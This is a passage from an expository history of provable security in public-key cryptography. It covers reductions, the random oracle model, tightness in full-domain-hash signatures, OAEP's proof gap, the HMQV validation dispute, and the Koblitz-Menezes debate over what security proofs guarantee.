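1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary submits any ciphertexts it likes, and the challenger decrypts them.
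3. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length. The challenger flips a coin, encrypts one of them and returns the result, called the target.
4. The adversary may submit more ciphertexts for decryption, but not the target.
5. The adversary guesses which message the target contains.

The adversary's advantage is the distance between its probability of guessing correctly and one half. The system is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. An adversary is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the key, and its advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in that length.

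Few users would decrypt an opponent's ciphertexts on request, but the fourth step matters because it excludes any system that lets an adversary change an encrypted message in a predictable way. Rabin's system allows this. Multiplying the ciphertext 23 by 4 gives 92, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 77, and 15 is the encryption of 20, because 20² = 400 = 5 × 77 + 15. An adversary can thus double a message without reading it, for example to outbid a rival in a sealed-bid auction. In the game, the adversary can submit 15, receive 20 and divide by two to get the original message, 10.

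### Unforgeability

Digital signatures needed their own definition of security. Goldwasser and colleagues complained that designers had called signature systems secure without specifying the attack, so it was no surprise that unforeseen attacks broke them. Goldwasser and colleagues classified attacks by what the adversary can access and what it achieves. The adversary may have only the public key, may see signatures on messages it did not choose, or may request signatures on messages of its choice and adapt each request to the previous answers. It may obtain the private key, the ability to sign any message, a signature on one particular message, or a signature on some new message that could be nonsense.

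The signature system of H. Ong, Claus Schnorr and Adi Shamir shows why these distinctions matter. They proved that recovering the private key was as hard as factoring, even for an adversary who could request signatures. But the proof needed to rule out forgery, not just key recovery, and John Pollard then found a way to forge a signature on any message without the private key.

Goldwasser and colleagues adopted a definition that combines the most powerful adversary with the least ambitious goal. The challenger gives the adversary a public key and signs any messages it requests, one after another. The adversary wins if it produces a valid signature on any message it did not request. They considered this access realistic, since a notary has to sign almost any document people bring. Rabin's basic system does not meet the definition, because an adversary can pick 45 as a signature, square it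 modulo the public key to get 23, and present 45 as a valid signature on the message 23.

They also built a system that met the definition if factoring is hard, which Rivest's argument had seemed to rule out. It uses two public operations on a suitable set of numbers. The operation f₀ squares a number modulo n, and f₁ squares it and multiplies by 4, also modulo n. (Both replace a result above n/2 by its negative, which makes them reversible.) Only someone who knows the prime factors of n can feasibly undo them. Two numbers x and y with f₀(x) = f₁(y) form a "claw", and anyone who finds one can factor n. For n = 77, 9 and 1 form a claw, because 9² = 81 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 77, and 4 × 1² is also 4. Adding 9 and 2 × 1 gives 11, a factor of 77.

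To authenticate a string of bits, the signer starts from a published random number r. The signer goes through the bits in order, applying the inverse of f₀ for each 0 and the inverse of f₁ for each 1, and publishes the final number. Anyone can check it by applying f₀ and f₁ in the reverse order and confirming that the result is r. A forger who finds a valid final number for a different string has a second path to r. Where the two paths join, one arrives through f₀ and the other through f₁, which reveals a claw. The full system uses a tree of random numbers so that the signer never uses the same one to authenticate two strings.

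The procedure that turns a forger into a factoring method chooses r itself so that it can answer the forger's requests. A real signer has already picked r at random and will not change it, so an attacker can't run the procedure with the signer in the forger's place. Goldwasser and two colleagues, one of them Rivest, wrote that Williams's paper had been "misled by Rivest".

### How a reduction works

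Most later proofs center on a reduction, an algorithm that uses a successful adversary to solve a hard problem. They assume that the adversary wins the security game in time t with probability ε.

1. The reduction receives an instance of the hard problem, such as a number to factor.
2. It builds a public key that contains the instance and gives the key to the adversary. The key has to look like any other.
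3. It plays the challenger and answers the adversary's requests for signatures or decryptions, although it has no private key. The adversary must not be able to notice the difference, since it might then stop working.
4. It converts the adversary's winning answer into a solution of the problem.
5. The author of the proof calculates how long all this takes and how often it succeeds.

If nobody can solve the problem in that time with that probability, no such adversary exists. Rabin's proof had no third step, so it gave no protection against someone who could obtain signatures. The third step is usually the hardest to design, because the reduction must do, without the private key, what only the key's owner should be able to do.

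In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) compares a reduction to a wrapper of code around the attacker's program. If that program breaks the system, the program and wrapper together break RSA or factor numbers.

The founders of the method also claimed that it rightly directed cryptanalysis at the basic problems and ciphers. Good ones are rare, so experts can study each for years. There are many more protocols, and people often build bad ones out of good parts. Bellare's example is using DES to encrypt each block of a file separately. Identical blocks then give identical ciphertexts, which leaks information about the file through no fault of DES.

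Bellare thought the most important step was writing down the model and the definition, which proves nothing by itself. For that reason Bellare found the name "provable security" somewhat misleading and sometimes used "reductionist security". If the assumption behind a proof turns out to be false, the proof no longer shows that the system is secure, though the system may still be secure.

### The practice-oriented programme

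Until the early 1990s these ideas had almost no effect on the systems that people used, partly because the encryption was inefficient. A system in Goldwasser and Micali's style encrypts one bit at a time and turns each bit into a number as long as the key, so with a 1,000-bit key the ciphertext is a thousand times as long as the message. Theorists had also left out ciphers such as DES, which most practical systems relied on, and had stated their results in terms of polynomials rather than the actual numbers an engineer needs to choose a key length.

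Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway set out to change this in a series of papers that began in 1993. They built on good ciphers, assuming that nobody without the key can distinguish such a cipher's outputs from a random function's. They also calculated exactly how much security a reduction preserves.

One result, obtained with Joe Kilian, concerns a standard way for banks to use DES to compute a tag that shows whether anyone has altered a message. Suppose an adversary sees the tags of q messages, each n blocks long, and the cipher's blocks have l bits. The probability of forging a new tag is then at most

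ε + (3q²n² + 1) / 2ˡ,

where ε is the chance of distinguishing the cipher from a random function with comparable effort. DES has 64-bit blocks. For about a million (2²⁰) messages of 16 blocks, the second term is roughly 1 in 22,000. For 2²⁸ such messages it exceeds 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Bart Preneel and Paul van Oorschot had an attack that works after about 2³² messages, so the guarantee runs out not far below the point where an attack becomes possible. A bank can use the formula to decide when to change its keys.

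### The random oracle model

For public-key encryption and signatures, Bellare and Rogaway could not find efficient systems with proofs from the usual assumptions alone. Engineers already had efficient systems that used hash functions, but no definition captured everything that people expected of a hash function. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed to treat the function in the proof as a random oracle. This is an imaginary public box that gives a random answer to each new query and repeats the answer if the same query comes again. The honest users and the adversary can all query it. Amos Fiat and Shamir had used such a model in 1986, and Bellare and Rogaway turned it into a general recipe:

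1. Define the security goal in a world where everyone shares a random oracle.
2. Design an efficient system for that world.
3. Prove that it meets the definition.
4. Replace the oracle with a real hash function.

They stressed that the last step is a heuristic. A real hash function has a short public description, so it can't be random.

The same paper uses the model to prove an encryption system secure. The sender picks a random number r and sends it encrypted with a function f such as RSA, along with the message XORed with G(r), where G is the random oracle. An adversary who has not queried G at r learns nothing about the message, because G(r) acts as a one-time pad. If the adversary does query G at r, the reduction can find r in the list of queries, because it runs the oracle, and so invert f. Encrypting a message of any length takes one RSA operation and some hashing.

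The dispute over the model began soon afterwards. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi described systems that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. One can build such a system by modifying a secure signature system so that the signer reveals the private key whenever the message is a short program that computes the hash function. The security proof holds because no short program computes a random oracle, but every real hash function has such a program, and an attacker can submit it to get the key.

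Bellare answered that no one would design such a system for use, and that the practical proposals contained nothing similar. Bellare and Rogaway had warned in 1993 that the system must be independent of the hash function, though they could not define independence precisely. Bellare also argued that a proof in the model rules out a real class of attacks. Cryptanalysts who attack a system that combines hashing and number theory usually treat the hash function as random, and the proof shows that all such attacks fail unless the mathematical problem is easy. The course note *The Random Oracle Model* adds that no practical protocol with such a proof had been broken when used with a good hash function.

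The counterexample refutes any general claim that a proof in the model carries over to real systems. But its flaw was inserted deliberately, so it is weak evidence that an ordinary design will fail. The choice of hash function still needs care. Bellare and Rogaway advised against using MD5 directly, because anyone who knows a message's hash and length can compute the hash of certain longer messages without seeing the original. They suggested cutting off part of the output or restricting the length of the input.

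### Full-domain-hash signatures

RSA has a public modulus N and a public exponent e. Anyone can raise a number to the power e modulo N, but only the owner of the private key can feasibly reverse this and take an e-th root. Engineers signed a message by hashing it and taking the e-th root of the hash. An MD5 hash is only 128 bits, much shorter than N, so the PKCS #1 standard of the time padded it with fixed bytes. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no attack on this scheme, but they could not prove it secure either, because the padded hashes are a tiny and highly structured subset of the numbers below N. They proposed using a hash function whose outputs cover the whole range, and called the resulting scheme full-domain hash.

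*The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) contains the proof. The reduction receives N, e and a random number y, and has to find the e-th root of y modulo N. It gives N and e to a forger as a public key. The forger requests hashes and signatures, which the reduction has to supply without the private key.

The reduction does this by choosing the signature before the hash. Suppose N = 77 and e = 7. When the forger asks for the hash of a message, the reduction picks a random number, 2, and computes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by 77. It gives 51 as the hash, which looks random because 2 was chosen at random. If the forger later asks for a signature on the message, the reduction returns 2, which is valid because 2⁷ leaves 51, the message's hash.

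The reduction picks one query at random in advance and returns y as the hash of that query's message. If the forger then forges a signature on that message, the signature is the e-th root of y and the reduction has succeeded. If the forger picks a different message, the attempt fails. The forger chooses among all the messages it has hashed, so the reduction picks the right query only about once in q attempts, where q is the number of queries.

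If a forger always succeeds in time t, the reduction takes time of about t × q to invert RSA. So if inverting RSA takes time T, the proof shows only that forging takes at least about T/q. The factor q is the tightness gap, and a reduction is called tight if this factor is close to 1.

Bellare and Rogaway considered an adversary who computes 2⁶⁰ hashes and obtains 2³⁰ signatures. The adversary can compute hashes without the signer's help, so only computing power limits their number. If the chance of inverting RSA with the same effort is 2⁻⁶¹, the proof for full-domain hash allows a chance of forgery of about one half. To compensate, a user has to choose a larger modulus. Bellare and Rogaway estimated that it needs 3,447 bits to give the guarantee that a tight proof would give at 1,024 bits. The time for an RSA signature grows roughly as the cube of the modulus length, so each signature would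 take about 38 times as long.

Coron's *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (2000) reduced the gap without changing the system. Its reduction hides y in many of the hashes, multiplying it by a random factor each time so that the hashes look unrelated. Suppose the target y is 5. The reduction picks 2 as before and computes 2⁷, which is 51 modulo 77. It multiplies this by 5 to get 255, which is 24 modulo 77, and announces 24 as the hash. If the forger signs this message, the signature is 52, the seventh root of 24. Halving it gives 26, the seventh root of 5.

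The drawback is that the reduction can't sign a message whose hash contains y, so the attempt fails if the forger requests a signature on one. Coron therefore put y into only about one in q_sig hashes, where q_sig is the number of signatures the forger may request. The reduction can then answer every signature request about 37% of the time, and the forgery is on a message whose hash contains y about once in q_sig attempts. Together these probabilities give a gap of about 2.7 × q_sig, which no longer depends on the number of hash queries. This is an improvement because a signer can refuse to sign more than 2²⁰ or 2³⁰ messages with one key.

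Bellare and Rogaway had solved the problem another way in 1996, by changing the system. In their probabilistic signature scheme (PSS), the signer mixes a random value into every message before hashing it. The reduction can then keep the hashes it uses for signing separate from those the forger requests. It hides y in all the requested hashes, so it can use any forgery and doesn't have to guess.

| System and proof | Tightness gap | Bound on the chance of forgery if RSA falls with chance 2⁻⁶¹ | Guaranteed work to forge if RSA takes 2¹²⁸ steps |
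|---|---|---|---|
| Full-domain hash, Bellare and Rogaway | About 2⁶⁰ | About 1/2 | About 2⁶⁸ |
| Full-domain hash, Coron | About 2³¹ | About 1 in 800 million | About 2⁹⁷ |
| PSS | About 1 | About 2⁻⁶¹ | About 2¹²⁸ |

(For 2⁶⁰ hash queries and 2³⁰ signatures.)

The figures for PSS hold only if the random values and hashes are long enough. The theorem adds a small error term for coincidences. With the 128-bit lengths that Bellare and Rogaway gave as an example, this term would be about 2% after 2⁶⁰ queries, but longer values make it negligible.

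A tightness gap weakens the guarantee even if nobody can exploit it. Coron's better proof for full-domain hash strengthened the guarantee without making the scheme itself any safer. Bellare and Rogaway made clear that they considered the scheme better than the unproved standards despite the gap. But a user who wants the theorem to justify a particular key length needs a key long enough to make up for the gap. Anyone who ignores the gap is trusting the system for some reason other than the theorem.

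### OAEP

In 1994 Bellare and Rogaway published optimal asymmetric encryption padding (OAEP), a way to prepare a message for encryption with RSA or a similar function f. It adds much less to the length of a message than their 1993 system does. The sender appends a block of zeros to the message x, picks a random string r and computes

s = (x followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r),

t = r ⊕ H(s),

where G and H are hash functions. The ciphertext is f applied to s and t together. The receiver reverses f, computes r = t ⊕ H(s), and then recovers x and the zeros from s ⊕ G(r). If the zeros are not there, the receiver rejects the ciphertext. The purpose of the zeros is to stop anyone from producing a valid ciphertext except by starting from a message. The paper contained a proof in the random oracle model, and readers took it to cover adversaries who can obtain decryptions.

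The PKCS #1 standard, which browsers used to protect web traffic, had a simpler padding with no proof. It placed two fixed bytes and some random ones in front of the message. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to read a message encrypted this way by sending modified ciphertexts to a server. If c is the encryption of m, then multiplying c by the encryption of a number k gives an encryption of k × m, much as multiplying by 4 doubled the message in Rabin's system. The server decrypts the product and usually reports an error, but it responds differently if the result happens to begin with the two fixed bytes. The attacker then knows that k × m lies in a narrow range. After about a million attempts, only one value of m is left.

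The attack needed the server to reveal only whether a ciphertext had the right format. The chosen-ciphertext game covers this attack because it allows the adversary to see full decryptions. RSA's company revised the standard the same year and adopted OAEP. According to Bellare, it did so because OAEP had a proof of resistance to chosen-ciphertext attacks and was just as practical as the old padding. Bleichenbacher's attack did not work on OAEP, although OAEP's designers had not thought of it. MasterCard and Visa also used OAEP in a protocol for encrypting card numbers.

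OAEP had alternatives whose proofs needed no random oracle. Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor described one in 1991, but it was many orders of magnitude too slow. Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a much faster one in 1998. Its decryption took about five times as long as OAEP's, and its proof depended on a newer and less studied assumption. Bellare concluded that nobody could say whether OAEP or the Cramer-Shoup system had the better guarantee.

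In 2000 Shoup discovered a gap in the proof for OAEP. Bellare and Rogaway had correctly proved that the system was secure if the adversary can obtain decryptions only before it sees the target ciphertext, but they had not proved that it was secure if the adversary can continue to obtain them afterwards. Later papers had repeated the stronger claim without supplying the missing step.

The gap was in how the reduction answers requests for decryption. It has no private key, so it looks through the adversary's queries to G and H. The idea is that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without querying G at r and H at s, so the reduction can find both on its lists and work out the message. This is true until the target appears. The challenger made the target with values r*, s* and t*, and the adversary may be able to reuse r* without ever querying G there. Suppose it picks a change Δ to the message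 and forms

s = s* ⊕ (Δ followed by zeros),

t = t* ⊕ H(s*) ⊕ H(s).

The receiver of this ciphertext computes t ⊕ H(s) = t* ⊕ H(s*) = r*, the same random string as in the target. Unmasking s with G(r*) gives the original message changed by Δ, with the zeros intact, so the ciphertext is valid. Because it also differs from the target, the challenger has to decrypt it, and the adversary can then undo the change to recover the original message. The reduction, however, finds no entry for r* on its list, so it wrongly rejects the ciphertext.

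To do this, an adversary has to turn f(s*, t*) into f(s, t) without being able to invert f. Shoup described a kind of function that makes this possible. It leaves s readable and hides only t, and anyone can alter t while it is encrypted. Such a function could still be hard to invert as a whole. Nobody knows whether one exists, but Shoup proved that one does in a hypothetical world with a suitable extra oracle. So no proof that treats f and the adversary as black boxes can show that OAEP is secure for every f that is hard to invert. Shoup proposed a modified version, OAEP+, with a complete proof.

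RSA does not have this weakness. Shoup proved OAEP secure for RSA with the exponent 3, using a method for solving certain equations that its inventor, Don Coppersmith, had regarded as a reason to avoid that exponent. Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues covered the other exponents in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. They proved that OAEP is secure if recovering s alone is hard, and that for RSA anyone who can recover s can recover everything. Shoup remarked that RSA-OAEP was secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design", since the result depends on algebraic properties of RSA that the original argument did not use.

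The repaired proof is far from tight. The reduction may have to try every pair of queries to G and H, so if an adversary makes 2⁶⁰ queries to each, the reduction may need 2¹²⁰ RSA computations. Factoring the modulus would have been much quicker for the 1,024-bit keys then in use, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. Boldyreva later observed in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the situation was even worse, because the analysis allowed the adversary only one target ciphertext.

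For about six years, cryptographers believed that the proof established more than it did, and from 1998 the PKCS #1 standard relied on that belief. Adopting OAEP still looks sound. It resisted the known attack that had broken the earlier padding, and the missing theorem turned out to be true for RSA. Luck played a part, as Shoup acknowledged. The episode is also evidence that publishing a proof invites correction. Because the claim was precise, Shoup could identify the missing step and others could work out what extra assumption would fill the gap.

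In 2001 James Manger broke implementations of OAEP through a side channel, meaning information that an implementation leaks and the mathematical description omits. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019), a survey by two leading critics of the method, cites the attack as an example. In the security game, the receiver either returns a message or rejects the ciphertext. A program following the standard could reject at two points. It first checked that the decrypted number was small enough to begin with a zero byte, and later checked the padding. If the two rejections produced different error messages or took different amounts of time, an attacker could tell which check had failed.

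That was enough for an attack like Bleichenbacher's. The attacker multiplies the ciphertext by chosen factors and learns each time whether the decrypted result is below a known limit. With a 1,024-bit key, the attacker can recover the message in a little over a thousand attempts, compared with about a million against the old padding. The theorem for RSA-OAEP does not rule out this attack, because it assumes that the adversary receives the same answer for every rejected ciphertext. Bellare had warned in 1999 that the usual models left out timing attacks. The next version of PKCS #1 included an instruction to make the different errors indistinguishable.

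## Koblitz and Menezes's critique and the replies (2004 to 2007)

By the early 2000s, cryptographers expected almost every new public-key system to come with a reduction. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who had long worked on practical cryptography, thought these reductions were useful but overrated. Koblitz was one of two people who independently invented elliptic-curve cryptography in 1985. Menezes had helped design MQV, a protocol that many standards include.

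### The 2004 paper

In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2004) examined several typical proofs for public-key systems and compared each theorem with what informal reasoning suggested. Sometimes the two agreed, but in other cases Koblitz and Menezes thought there were convincing informal reasons to reject the conclusion that the formal language invited. They concluded that the theorem-proof method of pure mathematics was of limited relevance to cryptography and often produced confusing papers.

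One of their cases concerned full-domain-hash signatures. In 2003 Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang had nearly closed the tightness gap by adding a single bit. The signer hashes each message together with a 0 or a 1, so every message has two possible hashes. The reduction can place the hard problem in one hash and use the other for signing. A forger picks the hash containing the hard problem about half the time, so the gap falls to a factor of about 2. Koblitz and Menezes considered the extra bit insignificant in practice, and thought that anyone who trusted the new version could trust the old one.

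Koblitz and Menezes also complained that authors advertised a proof, gave a loose reduction, and then recommended key lengths that would make sense only if the reduction were tight. They thought people who consider reductions very important should choose key lengths that account for the looseness and accept a slower system.

Koblitz and Menezes also disliked the word "proof", because most people accept a proved theorem without question and expect only specialists to read the proof. They preferred "argument", because any well-educated person can try to follow an argument and perhaps object to it, and nobody expects even a good argument to be completely certain.

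### Five parts of a security claim

In their 2019 survey, Koblitz and Menezes divided provable security into four parts and added a fifth that authors should supply. A reader can check each part of a security claim separately.

| Part | What it should contain | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the system | Every step, including how users choose parameters and check what they receive | It assumes that incoming data has the right form, and an attacker sends data that doesn't |
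| Security definition | The adversary's goal, access and computing power | Real attackers can do more, such as measure how long a computation takes |
| Hardness assumption | The problems that have to be hard, and any component treated as ideal | The evidence is weak, or the real component differs from the ideal one |
| Proof | A demonstration that a successful adversary would refute an assumption | It contains an error, relies on an algorithm that nobody knows how to write down, or is too loose to matter |
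| Interpretation | An accurate account, for users, of what the theorem guarantees | Users believe that it covers other attacks or shorter keys |

If the definition omits a real attack, someone can break the system even though the theorem is true, as Manger did with implementations of OAEP. A gap in the proof removes the assurance, but the system may still be secure, as OAEP turned out to be when used with RSA.

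Faults in the description are easy to miss because they often carry over into the proof. If a protocol tells Bob to send Alice a certain kind of number, whoever writes the proof may assume that he does and never consider what happens if he sends something else. In 2005 an omission of this sort started the best-known dispute in the debate.

### MQV's validation step

Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper described a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Everyone knows a prime p and a number g. Alice picks a secret number x and sends X = gˣ modulo p, and Bob picks a secret number y and sends Y = gʸ modulo p. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, and both get gˣʸ modulo p. An eavesdropper can't feasibly find x or y. But neither person can tell who sent the number they received, so an attacker can pose as Bob.

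MQV, which dates from 1995, fixes this by mixing in long-term keys. Alice has a private key a and a public key A = gᵃ, and Bob has b and B = gᵇ. From X and Y they compute two further numbers, d and e. Then

Alice computes (Y × Bᵉ)^(x + da),

Bob computes (X × Aᵈ)^(y + eb),

and both results equal g^((x + da)(y + eb)). They hash this number to get a session key. The messages are the same as in the original exchange, and the computation takes only about 25% longer. By 2005 the US National Security Agency had chosen MQV to protect government information, including some classified material.

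The powers of g form a small group within the numbers modulo p, and the group has a prime number of members, q. MQV includes a validation step to check that the numbers people use belong to this group. MQV's designers added the step as a precaution against known attacks, and it can require each user to do an extra exponentiation, the slowest operation in the protocol.

### Krawczyk's HMQV and Menezes's attack

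On 14 June 2005 the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk submitted *HMQV* (Krawczyk 2005), a paper on MQV, to an online archive. He had tried to prove MQV secure under a definition he had developed with Ran Canetti, and found that the protocol failed to meet many of its designers' goals. He proposed a variant, also called HMQV, which computes d and e by hashing X and Y together with the users' identities. The paper contained proofs for this variant and stated that it "provably dispenses" with the slow validation step. Users only had to check that the number they received was not zero.

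Menezes answered within two weeks with *Another Look at HMQV*, which showed how an attacker could use the missing check to find Bob's long-term private key. The simplest attack is on the one-pass version, which suits email because only the sender needs to be online. Alice sends X, and Bob computes the session key by hashing (X × Aᵈ)ᵇ.

Suppose p = 331 and the group has 11 members, so Bob's private key is between 1 and 10. Say it is 8. The attacker registers as an ordinary user but chooses both A and X from the powers of 31, which lie outside the group. Then X × Aᵈ is also a power of 31, say 31.

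1. The powers of 31 modulo 331 repeat after three steps: 31, 299, 1. Bob computes 31⁸, which leaves 299.
2. Bob uses the resulting session key to authenticate a message. The attacker tries the three possible keys and finds that 299 gives the right one. Bob's private key must therefore leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.
3. The attacker repeats this with a new public key based on 64, whose powers repeat after five steps: 64, 124, 323, 150, 1. Bob gets 323, so his key leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.
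4. The only number from 1 to 10 with both remainders is 8.

With the check, Bob would have raised the attacker's number, 31, to the 11th power. Every member of the group gives 1 when raised to that power, but 31 gives 299, so he would have rejected it.

The attack also works at realistic sizes. With a 1,024-bit p and a 160-bit q, the larger set usually contains several short cycles like these, though the attack fails if (p − 1)/q is twice a prime. Groups based on elliptic curves have few or no short cycles, but the attacker can send a point from a different curve instead. The usual formulas for combining points don't use one of the curve's coefficients, so Bob would do the computation without noticing.

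The other versions of HMQV are harder to attack.

| Version | What the attacker needs | When Krawczyk now required the check |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass | A session key, or a message authenticated with it | Always |
| Two-pass | Bob's temporary secret y and a session key | If temporary secrets might leak |
| Three-pass | Bob's temporary secret y | If temporary secrets might leak |

Krawczyk had claimed that HMQV would withstand leaks of y. Such leaks are a realistic danger because many devices compute these secrets in advance and store them. Menezes added that an attacker might not need all of y. In one variant of the attack, an attacker who learned the last six bits of y from each of about 30 sessions could find b much more easily.

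### Krawczyk's answer

In early July Krawczyk added a preface to the paper. He thanked Menezes for finding an oversight in the proof that covered leaked secrets, where the reduction could not answer an adversary who sent a number from outside the group. He also agreed that the one-pass version always needed the check, but denied that the proof for the core protocol had a similar flaw. Menezes acknowledges in his paper that the flaw disappears if Bob reduces his exponent modulo q before using it. The specification left this step open, which explains part of the disagreement.

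Menezes and Krawczyk also judged the damage differently. Menezes called the omission "a fatal security weakness" and wrote that HMQV with the check restored was no faster than MQV. Krawczyk wrote that HMQV was at least as fast and still had better security guarantees. They differed little on speed, since HMQV with the check takes about as much computation as MQV. Omitting the check saved little for elliptic curves, because a fast form of it was available.

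Menezes also dismissed Krawczyk's seven criticisms of MQV. He argued that three weren't attacks, that three relied on leaks that would also defeat the repaired HMQV, and that one was a known limitation of every protocol with only two messages. He also pointed out how loose the proof was. The reduction for the signature method at the core of HMQV turns a forger that takes T steps into an algorithm that solves the hard problem in about 2¹⁷ × T² steps. If solving the problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, as with a 160-bit q, the theorem excludes only forgers that take fewer than about 2³¹·⁵ (three billion) steps, which is very little for a computer. Guaranteeing 80 bits of security would need a 354-bit q and a 7,000-bit p.

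HMQV is good evidence that a faulty proof can make a system less secure, because Krawczyk used the proof to justify removing a safeguard. It is weaker evidence against formal definitions. The definition Krawczyk used covered all of Menezes's attacks, so the error was in the proof. This also made it easy to show that the security claim was false.

### The essay in the *Notices*

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2007, when the *Notices of the AMS*, the magazine of the American Mathematical Society, published *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* (Koblitz, 2007). In part of the essay, Koblitz described fruitful contacts between the two fields, such as the use of elliptic curves. In the rest, he attacked provable security as an "over-hyped" idea that gave people "false confidence". He also accused cryptographers of rushing out minor papers to meet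 conference deadlines, and used HMQV as an example of what was wrong.

The December issue had letters from Oded Goldreich, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk, and the January issue had one from Avi Wigderson. Goldreich, a leading theorist, had already answered the 2004 paper at length. Ivan Damgård, a cryptographer at Aarhus University, wrote a calmer paper. In *My take on the Koblitz affair*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended Damgård's paper as the best place to start.

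### The case for proofs

We still learn something from a theorem that depends on an assumption. Wigderson wrote that such a theorem reduces a complicated situation with several hostile parties to a clean question about how hard one function is to compute. That question is easier to judge. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich gave the example of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. These proofs exist for hard problems, contrary to intuition, if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most people find believable. Katz added that most results in cryptography have to be conditional until someone settles whether P equals NP.

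Goldreich thought that Koblitz and Menezes paid too much attention to the proofs and too little to what cryptographers were proving. Writing definitions down exposes mistakes in them. For example, some textbooks had called an encryption system secure if nobody could work out the key, but a system that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged meets that definition.

In *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, Luca Trevisan described a paper on electronic voting whose list of seven or more requirements was still incomplete. The modern method instead describes an ideal election, with secret ballots and an announced total, and requires that an attacker can do nothing in the real system that would be impossible in the ideal one.

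The defenders admitted that some published proofs were wrong. Goldreich saw this as a reason to check proofs more carefully, since he considered them the only way to tell facts from conjectures. Barak similarly read the story of MQV and HMQV as a series of corrections guided by precise definitions. His reading has some merit, but the correction also depended on Menezes, who had a personal stake in MQV and knew what the missing check was for.

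They also argued that the alternative was worse. An engineer can test a bridge under the loads it will carry, but a cryptographic design faces attackers who look for whatever the designer failed to expect. Goldreich concluded that the designer's intuition is a poor guide, because the attacker's intuition is what matters. Krawczyk went further and wrote that there can be no empirical evidence that a design is secure.

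That claim is too strong. Failed attacks can't prove that a cipher is secure, but they are also the evidence behind every hardness assumption. In their 2019 survey, Koblitz and Menezes quote Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, who argue that formal reasoning can't show that attacks on a real system are infeasible either, because a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the system.

### Damgård on loose reductions

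Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, agreed with the critics about the limits of proofs. But he thought that even a loose reduction was valuable, because it rules out attacks that break a scheme without solving the hard problem. Design errors usually allow attacks of this kind. Bleichenbacher's attack on the old RSA padding did not help anyone invert RSA, and Damgård argued that any reduction to RSA would have excluded it.

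The figures for HMQV show how both sides could be right. With a reduction as loose as the one Menezes criticized, an attack that takes a million steps would give a way to solve the hard problem in about 2⁵⁷ steps. If the problem needs 2⁸⁰ steps, no such attack exists. The theorem therefore rules out very fast attacks, but it doesn't rule out one that takes 2⁴⁰ steps.

Damgård also defended designing systems so that a reduction is possible. An ingredient that seems to be added only to make the proof work may also block an attack that nobody has thought of. Goldreich made the same objection to the argument about Katz and Wang's extra bit. The proof relied on that bit, so Koblitz and Menezes could not simply transfer its conclusion to a system without it. They could conjecture that the older system was equally secure, but they had not shown it.

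One of Damgård's examples shows how hard this can be to settle. A spy records all the encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each one after reading what was on the last. Nobody had managed to prove that, with ordinary public-key encryption, the spy learns only the messages sent to those computers, though this seems obvious. A special kind of encryption did have a proof, but it required the sender and receiver to exchange extra messages and create new keys every time.

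Most practitioners used ordinary encryption anyway. Damgård saw nothing wrong with this as long as they understood the additional risk, and he thought theorists should help estimate it. His position seems better than treating the missing proof as irrelevant or decisive.

### Facts, wording and manners

By 2007 both sides accepted that security theorems are conditional, that definitions can omit real attacks and that published proofs can be wrong. They disagreed about how often proofs were wrong. Goldreich called the cases rare, and Katz thought mistakes happened occasionally but more often than cryptographers would like. Barak granted that cryptography might have somewhat more incorrect proofs and "crazy" assumptions than other areas of mathematics, which he attributed to the field's youth. None of their letters gave a count of wrong proofs, and Goldreich gave no figures for his assertion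 that systems based on intuition had failed far more often than those with rigorous analysis.

Much of the remaining dispute was about terminology. Koblitz and Menezes wanted to drop the term "provable security" because they thought it implied too much. Goldreich also disliked the term, but he thought "provable" was redundant because a scientist who says that a system is secure should already be able to show it. The defenders also disagreed with each other about methods. Goldreich wanted to abolish the random oracle model as a basis for security claims, while the critics were fairly comfortable with it.

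Some of the dispute was about academic manners. Goldreich had called the critique "reactionary", and Katz called Koblitz's essay "snobbery at its purest". Goldreich had also argued that the 2004 paper wasn't the kind of technical contribution the *Journal of Cryptology* published and should appear only as a position paper. Koblitz and Menezes refused to change the title, so the editor wrote a preface explaining what kind of paper it was. In *Mathematicians vs. Cryptographers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the *Notices* essay a rant but did not disagree with its complaints about careless research and too many minor papers. Those complaints may have been fair, but they have little bearing on whether a correct reduction is good evidence.

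Both sides gave some ground. Krawczyk had corrected the HMQV paper within weeks, though he maintained in his 2007 letter that the change was not substantial. Katz wrote in *The Koblitz Controversy* (2007) that the earlier papers by Koblitz and Menezes "contained some valid points", and he repeated this in a 2010 comment on Richard Lipton's *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*. He still thought they were rejecting too much.

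Koblitz and Menezes moderated some of their claims. The abstract of their 2004 paper in the online archive said that the theorem-proof method was "of limited relevance", but the abstract published in the journal in 2007 said "often of limited relevance". Menezes wrote in 2005 that "the HMQV protocols are insecure", but in their 2019 survey he and Koblitz said only that certain versions were.

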